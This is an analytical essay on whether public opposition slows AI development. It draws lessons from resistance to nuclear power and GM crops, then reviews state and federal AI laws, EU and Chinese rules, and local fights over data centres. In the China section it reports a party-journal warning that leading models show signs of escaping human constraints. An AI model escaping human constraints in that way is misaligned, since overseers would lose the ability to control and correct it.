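The economic case for American reactors was weak because utilities already had more capacity than they needed, and this made the reactors easy to abandon. Opposition can also weaken the economic case. In West Germany, lawsuits and new safety rules slowed construction, and during the delays, forecasts of electricity demand fell and utilities cancelled the plants. A 1981 article in a nuclear-industry magazine, cited by Kolb, estimated that the delays and new rules had raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. The industry had a reason to blame its opponents, so the estimate may be too high.

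Public opposition has also prevailed against profitable technologies. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, the year of the European declaration, according to *Go mobilize? Lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* by Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests. His *Efficacy of AI activism: have we ever said no?* reports that Germany's 2010 decision to extend its reactors' lives was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. The government reversed the decision the next year.

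A technology is easier to refuse when a substitute is available. European supermarkets, for example, could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at little cost. But if substitutes mattered a great deal, countries that imported most of their energy should have been more reluctant to cancel reactors. Kolb found no significant relationship between energy imports and cancellations, and Italy gave up nuclear power even though it imported most of its energy. For stem cells, the substitute arrived in 2007, six years after the American limits began.

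These were all civilian programmes, so it is hard to use them to test whether military urgency protects a technology. France had nuclear weapons and built nearly all its planned reactors, but the United States also had them and lost 40% of its planned reactors, by Kolb's count. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s, although some of its politicians thought the bomb vital to national security. Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of that decision by only 1 to 15 percentage points.

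None of these conditions is present in every case of delay. A building site, a shop shelf, a veto point or a public budget gives somebody the chance to refuse a technology. Refusing it means losing less when the technology has weak economics, a substitute or no military urgency. The decision-maker's own losses probably matter most, and they can be much smaller than everyone else's. Germany's 2011 reversal on nuclear energy cost power companies billions, but Angela Merkel was worried about a state election.

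### Famous because people resisted them

Nuclear power and GM crops often appear in discussions like this one because people resisted them, and relying on such cases exaggerates how often resistance works. Suppose 50 new technologies worry the public and opposition slows five of them. Someone who studies only the best-known fights will mostly pick from those five and may conclude that worry usually causes delay, when it does so in only one case in ten.

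Comparing countries helps because it includes places where the same technology went ahead. The comparison gives some evidence about where opponents win once a technology has become controversial, but not about how often public worry becomes a serious controversy.

The findings also depend on which countries are compared. Most earlier studies of anti-nuclear movements had compared some combination of France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Across Kolb's 18 countries, the correlation between open political institutions and lost reactors was only 0.11, but excluding the four countries that had never started a nuclear programme raised it to 0.51.

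There is also a bias in the other direction. One commenter on Harrison's essay pointed out that when protest stops a technology early, people later assume it was never viable. Successful campaigns may also be shorter than failed ones, and so less memorable.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects cases in which somebody could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Studying these cases is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but because the project looks for them on purpose, they can't show how common restraint is.

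The group has compared nuclear power with geoengineering, which includes cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Ethics boards can block such trials, much as courts and regulators can delay a reactor. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, regulators tend to refuse approval because people blame them if they approve something that goes wrong, but rarely if they block something useful.

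Geoengineering differs from the three main cases because opponents stopped much of the research itself. Harrison guesses that protest made scientists 30 to 60 percentage points more likely to cancel SCoPEx, a planned Harvard experiment. This is one of his highest estimates. The field was tiny, and many climate scientists disapproved of it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke this taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. Scientists' attitudes may therefore matter more than the public's when a field is young.

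AI Impacts seriously doubts whether anyone in its own cases had a strong incentive to go ahead. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but it isn't clear who could charge for it. A vaccine that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more. Opponents can delay a technology more easily when no company expects to collect most of the benefit.

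### Two that spread anyway

AI Impacts lists fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock, among the technologies that some countries resisted. It spread quickly in the United States, although by 2016 more Americans opposed it (51%) than favoured it (36%), according to Gallup. American landowners often own the oil and gas under their land, so many earned money from drilling. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in 2014, but the following year the state legislature took away cities' power to impose such bans, which removed the veto that local opponents had used.

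New York State also banned fracking, but its neighbour Pennsylvania, which sits on the same gas field, became the country's second-largest gas producer. New York's ban therefore affected drilling in the state much more than the national gas supply.

In vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, faced moral objections like those to stem-cell research. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought it was against God's will. The federal government largely refused to fund research on it, but couples were willing to pay clinics directly, and the first American baby conceived this way was born in 1981. By then most Americans approved, since a British couple had had a healthy daughter through the procedure in 1978. Stem-cell scientists had no such customers, so the loss of federal money was much more serious for them.

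### What to expect for AI

AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's weaknesses, because they need large sites, a lot of electricity and permission from local authorities. Their finances are more like those of fertility clinics, since the leading developers depend on customers and private investors. Cutting public research grants would therefore hurt universities but have little effect on these companies.

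Although people can avoid a chatbot, they can't easily avoid the AI in a search engine or their bank's software, just as American shoppers couldn't easily avoid GM maize. Companies also expect to keep much of the profit from AI, and governments want it for military use. Opponents of frontier AI development therefore face a harder task than opponents of GM food did.

The three cases suggest that opposition will delay the building of data centres more than AI research. The delay to a country's total computing power should also be shorter than the delay at any one site, because a developer can put the same chips in a different building, whereas a half-finished reactor can't be moved. Developers will probably shift projects to places where fewer people can block them, including other countries. If data centres are built as quickly in counties that oppose them as in counties that welcome them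 and have similar access to power, the comparison with nuclear power is misleading.

Restrictions aimed only at frontier development would be harder to enforce than restrictions on all data centres. AI Impacts notes that regulators can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

Opposition should slow adoption most where a use is visible, needs official permission and has a familiar alternative. Driverless taxis and police use of facial recognition meet all three conditions, while a writing assistant inside office software meets hardly any. Some of these uses also can't move abroad. If a country keeps AI out of its courts or schools, another country can't make up for that, just as nobody else took up BASF's potatoes for European farmers.

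Public opposition is likely to slow research mainly indirectly, through a shortage of computing power or a loss of revenue. Limits on use might also leave developers with less experience to learn from. After 1970, public opposition and regulation led companies to build fewer nuclear reactors, which gave them fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to advance towards dangerous systems without deploying them widely. It also doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work, since so many researchers have invested their careers in AI. If a leading developer had all the chips it needed but postponed a model because the public disliked it, that would be a more direct effect on private research than any in the three main cases.

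Timing should matter too. Denmark gave up nuclear power before spending much on it, while France kept building reactors after years of protest. Opponents of AI will probably do better in a county that has no data centres yet than in one where local tax revenue already depends on them.

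## Has public worry produced laws that slow AI developers?

American states have passed several laws on frontier AI since 2025, and Congress has passed none. The state laws make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't let officials stop a training run, and they are unlikely to hold up a release for long. Two legislatures voted for stricter rules, but the governor of one state vetoed them and the governor of the other had them softened. Public worry has probably mattered more in Congress, where attempts to take away the states' power to regulate AI have repeatedly failed.

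### A bill that could have stopped a release

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce these rules.

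The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found that between 59% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after telling people that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

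Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He had also said he was worried about a chilling effect on the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. But Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought the amended version would probably do more good than harm.

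California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so Newsom's decision was final. He took little political risk, because even if 70% of Californians wanted the bill, few of them were likely to base their vote on it.

### Laws that companies could accept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended making developers more open about risks, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires more openness. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

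| Law | Status | Main requirements | Could it delay training? | Could it delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, means of shutdown, yearly audits | Yes, until safeguards were in place | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No | Only while the developer writes the report |
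| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | Probably very little |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with independent audits every year from 2028 | No | Probably very little |

The RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this rule and brought the law closer to California's. In both states, the legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases, but the governor would not sign it.

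The laws that survived require little that the companies weren't already doing. Most leading developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and several already issued a report with each major model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. But the audits are yearly and need not delay any particular model.

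SB 53 could indirectly delay a model's release. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so a promise to withhold a model until certain safeguards work is now partly a legal duty. The developer can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, much less than a popular model could earn in a month. For the smallest company to which the main duties apply, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

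It is too early to measure how these laws have affected release dates. Only California's is in force, and companies seldom announce release dates far enough ahead for outsiders to detect a delay. Companies do release some models late for safety reasons, but not because of the law. McGuire points out that leading American labs are voluntarily keeping their most advanced models from the public because they fear misuse.

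Colorado's 2024 AI Act had the most demanding requirements for companies that use AI. It aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so it was more likely to slow adoption than frontier development. Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

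### The fight over state laws

Technology companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, and many want that rule to be lenient. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part.

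Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had just negotiated a five-year version of the proposal. Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI imitations, then withdrew her support. Once it was certain to fail, senators who liked the proposal had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Polls suggested that most voters opposed the ban, but senators heard most from organised opponents, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups and the music industry. State officials had a strong reason of their own to object, since the ban would have reduced their power. Public opinion probably made it safer for Republicans to side with the ban's opponents against the AI industry.

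Supporters of pre-emption kept trying. Republican leaders were looking for support for similar language again that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, but they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed:

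- In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

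None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state law. The measures may still deter states from regulating AI. Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department was suing, but the lawsuit may not have been the reason, since companies had lobbied against the law for two years and Governor Polis had doubts about it from the start.

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced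 in House*). It would bar states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits or incident reports. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bargaining has since moved in the states' favour. On 19 November, after her party won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace only the state laws that protect people less than it does. At the start of December the states could still regulate AI, and the new Congress will decide whether they can continue to do so.

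The American bias towards the status quo helped worried voters when the proposed change was a ban on state AI laws, but it now makes it harder for them to get strict federal rules from Congress.

### September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose suddenly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a warning, widely shared online, that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken".

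On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported a coordinated slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement in favour of one (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

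Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things he said would not happen. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Sacks and others claimed that Coxon had worked with groups hostile to the industry, but Coxon said he had acted alone.

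In the AP-NORC poll that followed, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important, while far more gave that rating to keeping AI under human control. Trump still had little reason to give way, because few people voted on the issue.

This was an unusually favourable moment for a slowdown, with most of the public and the heads of four leading developers apparently in favour, but no federal law followed in the next three months. Lawmakers became more willing to regulate, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. Garekar (2026) described Congress in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation unlikely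 before a serious incident.

It is hard to tell how much the company leaders were offering. They supported a *coordinated* slowdown, so each could keep going until the others stopped. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may also break antitrust law. A government could solve both problems by setting a common limit, so Trump's refusal mattered more than it would have if one company had decided to slow down on its own.

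### What $79 million bought

Political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national standard. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

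More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry therefore removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

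The industry grew more cautious as the November election approached. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races (Sledge, 2026, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina's Senate race, two groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

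Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. These results are weak evidence of whether voters punish AI money, because Democrats did well across the country and won both chambers of Congress. The groups that favour rapid AI development would have done badly even if nobody had cared about AI, since more of their money went to Republicans. They had put $18.5 million into Republicans and $11 million into Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

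*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping some Democrats win. But AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so the new Congress has no clear mandate to slow AI development.

Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but election results may understate its influence. A group with $100 million can make legislators hesitate to sponsor a strict bill without spending money against them, and nobody can count the bills they decide not to write. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

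Even if Congress wanted to slow AI, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a law. Supporters of stem-cell research faced the same obstacle in 2006, after Congress had passed their popular bill.

Voters could slow AI development without any new law if investors expect stricter rules and become less willing to finance data centres. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, which Smith attributes to the change in Congress. But share prices fall for many reasons, and a few days of trading can't show how much of the loss was due to fear of regulation.

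### Europe passes a law, then postpones part of it

The European Union has the strictest general AI law of the three powers, but public fear did not prompt it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when few Europeans were thinking about AI. ChatGPT's success later led the European Parliament to add rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They won some concessions, and the law passed in 2024.

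Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The three new American state laws don't give states the power to order this. The Commission's power covers only sales in Europe, so an American company could still finish a model and release it everywhere else.

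The EU has since postponed another part of the act, its rules for "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Industry and political leaders did more than the public to cause the postponement. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's weak competitiveness had impressed the Commission, also wanted a delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. Europeans still wanted regulation. In a survey published early in 2025, 84% thought that AI at work needed careful management.

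European law has delayed some AI products, and the delays with the clearest dates came from privacy law. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories that May, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish regulator asked for more information. Both delays affected adoption in Europe, but neither did much to slow frontier development because the models already existed.

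### China's leaders worry too

The Chinese public is among the most enthusiastic about AI, yet Chinese companies need the government's approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, they must assess their models' security and keep prohibited political content out of the answers. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. Baidu may have used some of those five months to improve the product, so regulation may not account for the whole delay. The rules exempt research and models that the public can't use.

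The government mainly wanted to control information. Companies and experts also persuaded it to soften a draft that would have required all training data and answers to be accurate. In this case, regulation delayed a release even though there was little public worry.

Ordinary people have influenced Chinese AI policy at least once. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how food-delivery apps set such tight deadlines that drivers broke traffic laws to meet them. The article caused an outcry, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 require platforms to protect delivery workers' rights. The change dealt with working conditions and did not threaten China's AI ambitions.

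Some of China's elite have become much more worried about frontier AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. That month the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle.

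A warning in a party journal doesn't oblige any developer to slow down, and China's leaders still want the country to lead in AI. But if they decided that frontier models threatened their control, they could restrict training without waiting for public opinion to change. The Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't rule out restrictions.

### Which government is closest to its public?

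Lundgren and Tallberg compared the preferences in their seven-country survey with the policies of the three powers. They concluded that the EU's approach fits public preferences best and the American approach fits them worst, even among Americans. American respondents preferred safety to innovation and government rules to company rules, whereas federal policy emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

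American policy does differ from what respondents wanted, but by less than the comparison suggests, because the comparison covers only the federal government. States have adopted rules aimed at safety. Most of these rules are modest, but they are closer to what respondents wanted than the federal approach is.

On three measures, China's policy fits Chinese opinion better than American policy fits American opinion, although the Chinese government faces no competitive elections. Chinese respondents shared their government's preference for national rules and state authority, and had no clear preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg still count China's preference for national rules as a departure from public opinion, because they compare it with opinion across all seven countries, which leaned towards international rules.

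The survey also offers a clue to whose views American policy reflects. Respondents with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, which is consistent with federal policy. But they were also more in favour of government authority over technology companies, so a government following their views would leave less to the companies. The views of the industry and the president explain federal policy better, though this part of the study was exploratory and combined all seven countries.

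Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how many months of delay people would accept. The FRONTIER Act's audits, for example, would be consistent with Americans' answers even if developers still released every model on schedule.

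## Is local opposition to data centres slowing AI?

Local opposition has cancelled some American data centres and delayed many more, but so far it has probably set back the growth of AI developers' computing power by at most a month or two. Most of the blocked projects were at an early stage, and companies are building record amounts elsewhere. The setback could grow from 2028, because in November 2026 several important states elected governors who want to pause construction.

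### Blocked, delayed or cancelled

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, though these made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but only to 843 in the second quarter.

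Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells the detailed version of its reports. Its public totals don't separate blocked projects, which have lost their permit or developer, from delayed ones, which may open only a few months late.

Other trackers count only cancelled projects. Heatmap Pro found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). The firm Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

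| Period | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156bn |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130bn |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64bn |

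Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. If Fortune and Data Center Watch counted roughly the same projects, only about a quarter of Data Center Watch's 75 projects were cancelled.

### Moratoria and ballots

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order places a one-year freeze on state permits for sites that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026). Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April in a dispute over exempting one $550 million project. Data Center Watch reports that the state came within one House vote of a ban.

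Maine's ban would have had little effect on AI. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, puts the state's planned data-centre capacity at less than 5 megawatts. New York's order could matter more, because by May large electricity users, including data centres, had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts to the state's grid. But many of those requests would never have led to a building, and a one-year freeze affects only projects that would have been ready for permits that year.

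In November the data centre industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics counted 46 measures that had passed or were about to, and that at least 17 were outright bans on large data centres. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported a data centre for Meta, which gives officials elsewhere a personal reason to refuse one.

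In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters opposed another data centre in their area, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question named the issue, so the second figure probably exaggerates how many people voted on it. But the result still makes AI look more important to voters than it did in September, when it ranked last of 13 issues.

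A local vote against a data centre doesn't always stop it. The town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, and construction began weeks later, Fortune reported. The developer had sued the township for refusing to rezone the land, and the township settled.

### What the counts measure

These counts use the announced costs of whole projects, which companies would have paid over several years. Data Center Watch's total for the first half of 2026 was $198 billion, equal to 28% of the $700 billion that CNBC expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure that year. Spending didn't necessarily fall by 28%, because some of the projects were only delayed and much of the money was never due to be spent in 2026.

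Announced costs can also be unreliable. Meta's project in Piqua would use up to 1.4 gigawatts, and its announced cost is $1 billion. Live in the Future gives $8–12 million a megawatt as the normal cost, which would be $11–17 billion for a 1.4-gigawatt site. The announced figure may therefore cover only the first stage.

Many announced data centres would never have opened even without local opposition. By April 2026, large users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 gigawatts of data-centre requests in Texas are not for real projects. According to CFA UK, the energy research firm BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects came from companies that had never built a data centre. AI developers lose nothing when residents defeat a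 project that had no customer, power or financing.

The counts also miss some losses. A developer that avoids hostile counties may never announce the project it would have built there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one, so there is no cancelled project to count.

### Thirty-eight gigawatts

Live in the Future claims that opposition has "stranded" 38 gigawatts of capacity, 2.5 times as much as the United States has in operation. The figure comes from a monthly tracker by Bernstein, an investment research firm. In the tracker's first issue, Dillard, Leslie and colleagues (2026, *US Industrials & Tech*) put stranded capacity at 32 gigawatts in April, or 11% of all planned projects in North America, and attributed its increase to local opposition.

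The larger number is plausible for June. If planned capacity had reached 338 gigawatts, as Live in the Future reports, 11% of it would be about 37 gigawatts. Opponents have therefore stranded about a ninth of what companies plan to build. This is a more useful comparison than the one with operating data centres, which is misleading because most planned capacity wouldn't exist yet even without opposition.

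Live in the Future also understates the growth in opposition, describing a rise of 46% in a year, apparently because it applied the previous year's percentage to the current year's plans. Dillard (2026), in *数据中心项目管道*, a Chinese summary of Bernstein's report, shows opposition rising from 0.9 gigawatts in April 2025 to 32.4 a year later. Over the same year, capacity under construction rose from 21 to 59 gigawatts.

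Some of the stranded capacity will be built elsewhere, and Live in the Future acknowledges that Bernstein's figure doesn't subtract it. For 35% of the stranded projects, nobody had disclosed who would run the data centre, which suggests that many were speculative. Bernstein also calculates that, at the current pace, companies would need ten years to build everything planned. Much of the stranded capacity would therefore not have opened soon.

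### Record building

The rest of the industry kept growing. In July, a week after New York's order, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised its forecast of American data centre capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 gigawatts. Companies worldwide proposed 84 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of the year, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026).

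Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to invest about $1.6 trillion in 2027 and $1.8 trillion in 2028, and did not change this forecast after the midterms (24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley* (2026)). But spending overstates physical growth because prices have risen. Amazon attributed most of its 2026 spending increase to the cost of memory chips, according to a Chinese report on the bank's analysis (卜's *大摩拆解：1.6万亿美元AI基建投资落空的三大推手*).

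Chip sales are a better guide to computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. It ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction in Texas, is planned to reach 6,400 megawatts and mostly serve Anthropic. Blocking one site of that size would matter more than blocking dozens of ordinary ones.

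New plans show slight signs of a slowdown. Developers added 36 gigawatts of proposals in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, 19% less than in the previous quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by the American Public Power Association. But the firm first estimated the previous quarter's total at 25 gigawatts, as CIO Dive reported, and the 19% fall implies a revised figure of about 44. The latest figure may also rise when the firm revises it.

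Most of the opposition is too recent to have affected the amount of computing power in use. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and the whole process from buying land to opening can take more than four years. A county that rejects a project in 2026 mostly reduces capacity in 2028 or later.

### Power, equipment and a pipeline

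Data centres also open late for reasons other than local opposition. Sightline Climate, a research firm, warned in February that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be delayed. It found that only 5 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 was under construction worldwide, and that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed a power source (Latitude Media, 2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two large cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. The group's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed in the six months to June by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those built for rent. The group has a commercial reason to criticise other trackers, but Bernstein's count of 59 gigawatts under construction in North America also makes Sightline's figure look much too low,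 even though some of that capacity is due after 2026.

Both sides agree that electricity is scarce. A grid connection takes five to seven years in some places, according to S&P Global, and high-voltage transformers take 80 to 100 weeks to arrive. Bernstein thinks that power, not capital, is now the main limit on new sites (The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*). Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or about 38% of what they will need.

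Local opposition may also make it harder to borrow, even for projects that nobody has blocked, as Morgan Stanley expects lenders to examine permits and power supplies more carefully after the midterms. But money is still plentiful. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has arranged for investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

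A zoning dispute adds no delay if the site would still have been waiting for electricity. Companies can also buy chips before they have the power to run them, which keeps chip sales up for a while but leaves the chips idle.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how hard it is to separate public opposition from other causes of delay. The data centre campus was to run on two gas-fired power plants and open in late 2026. The developer sought permission for each plant to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, and with the developer about to change its plans, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

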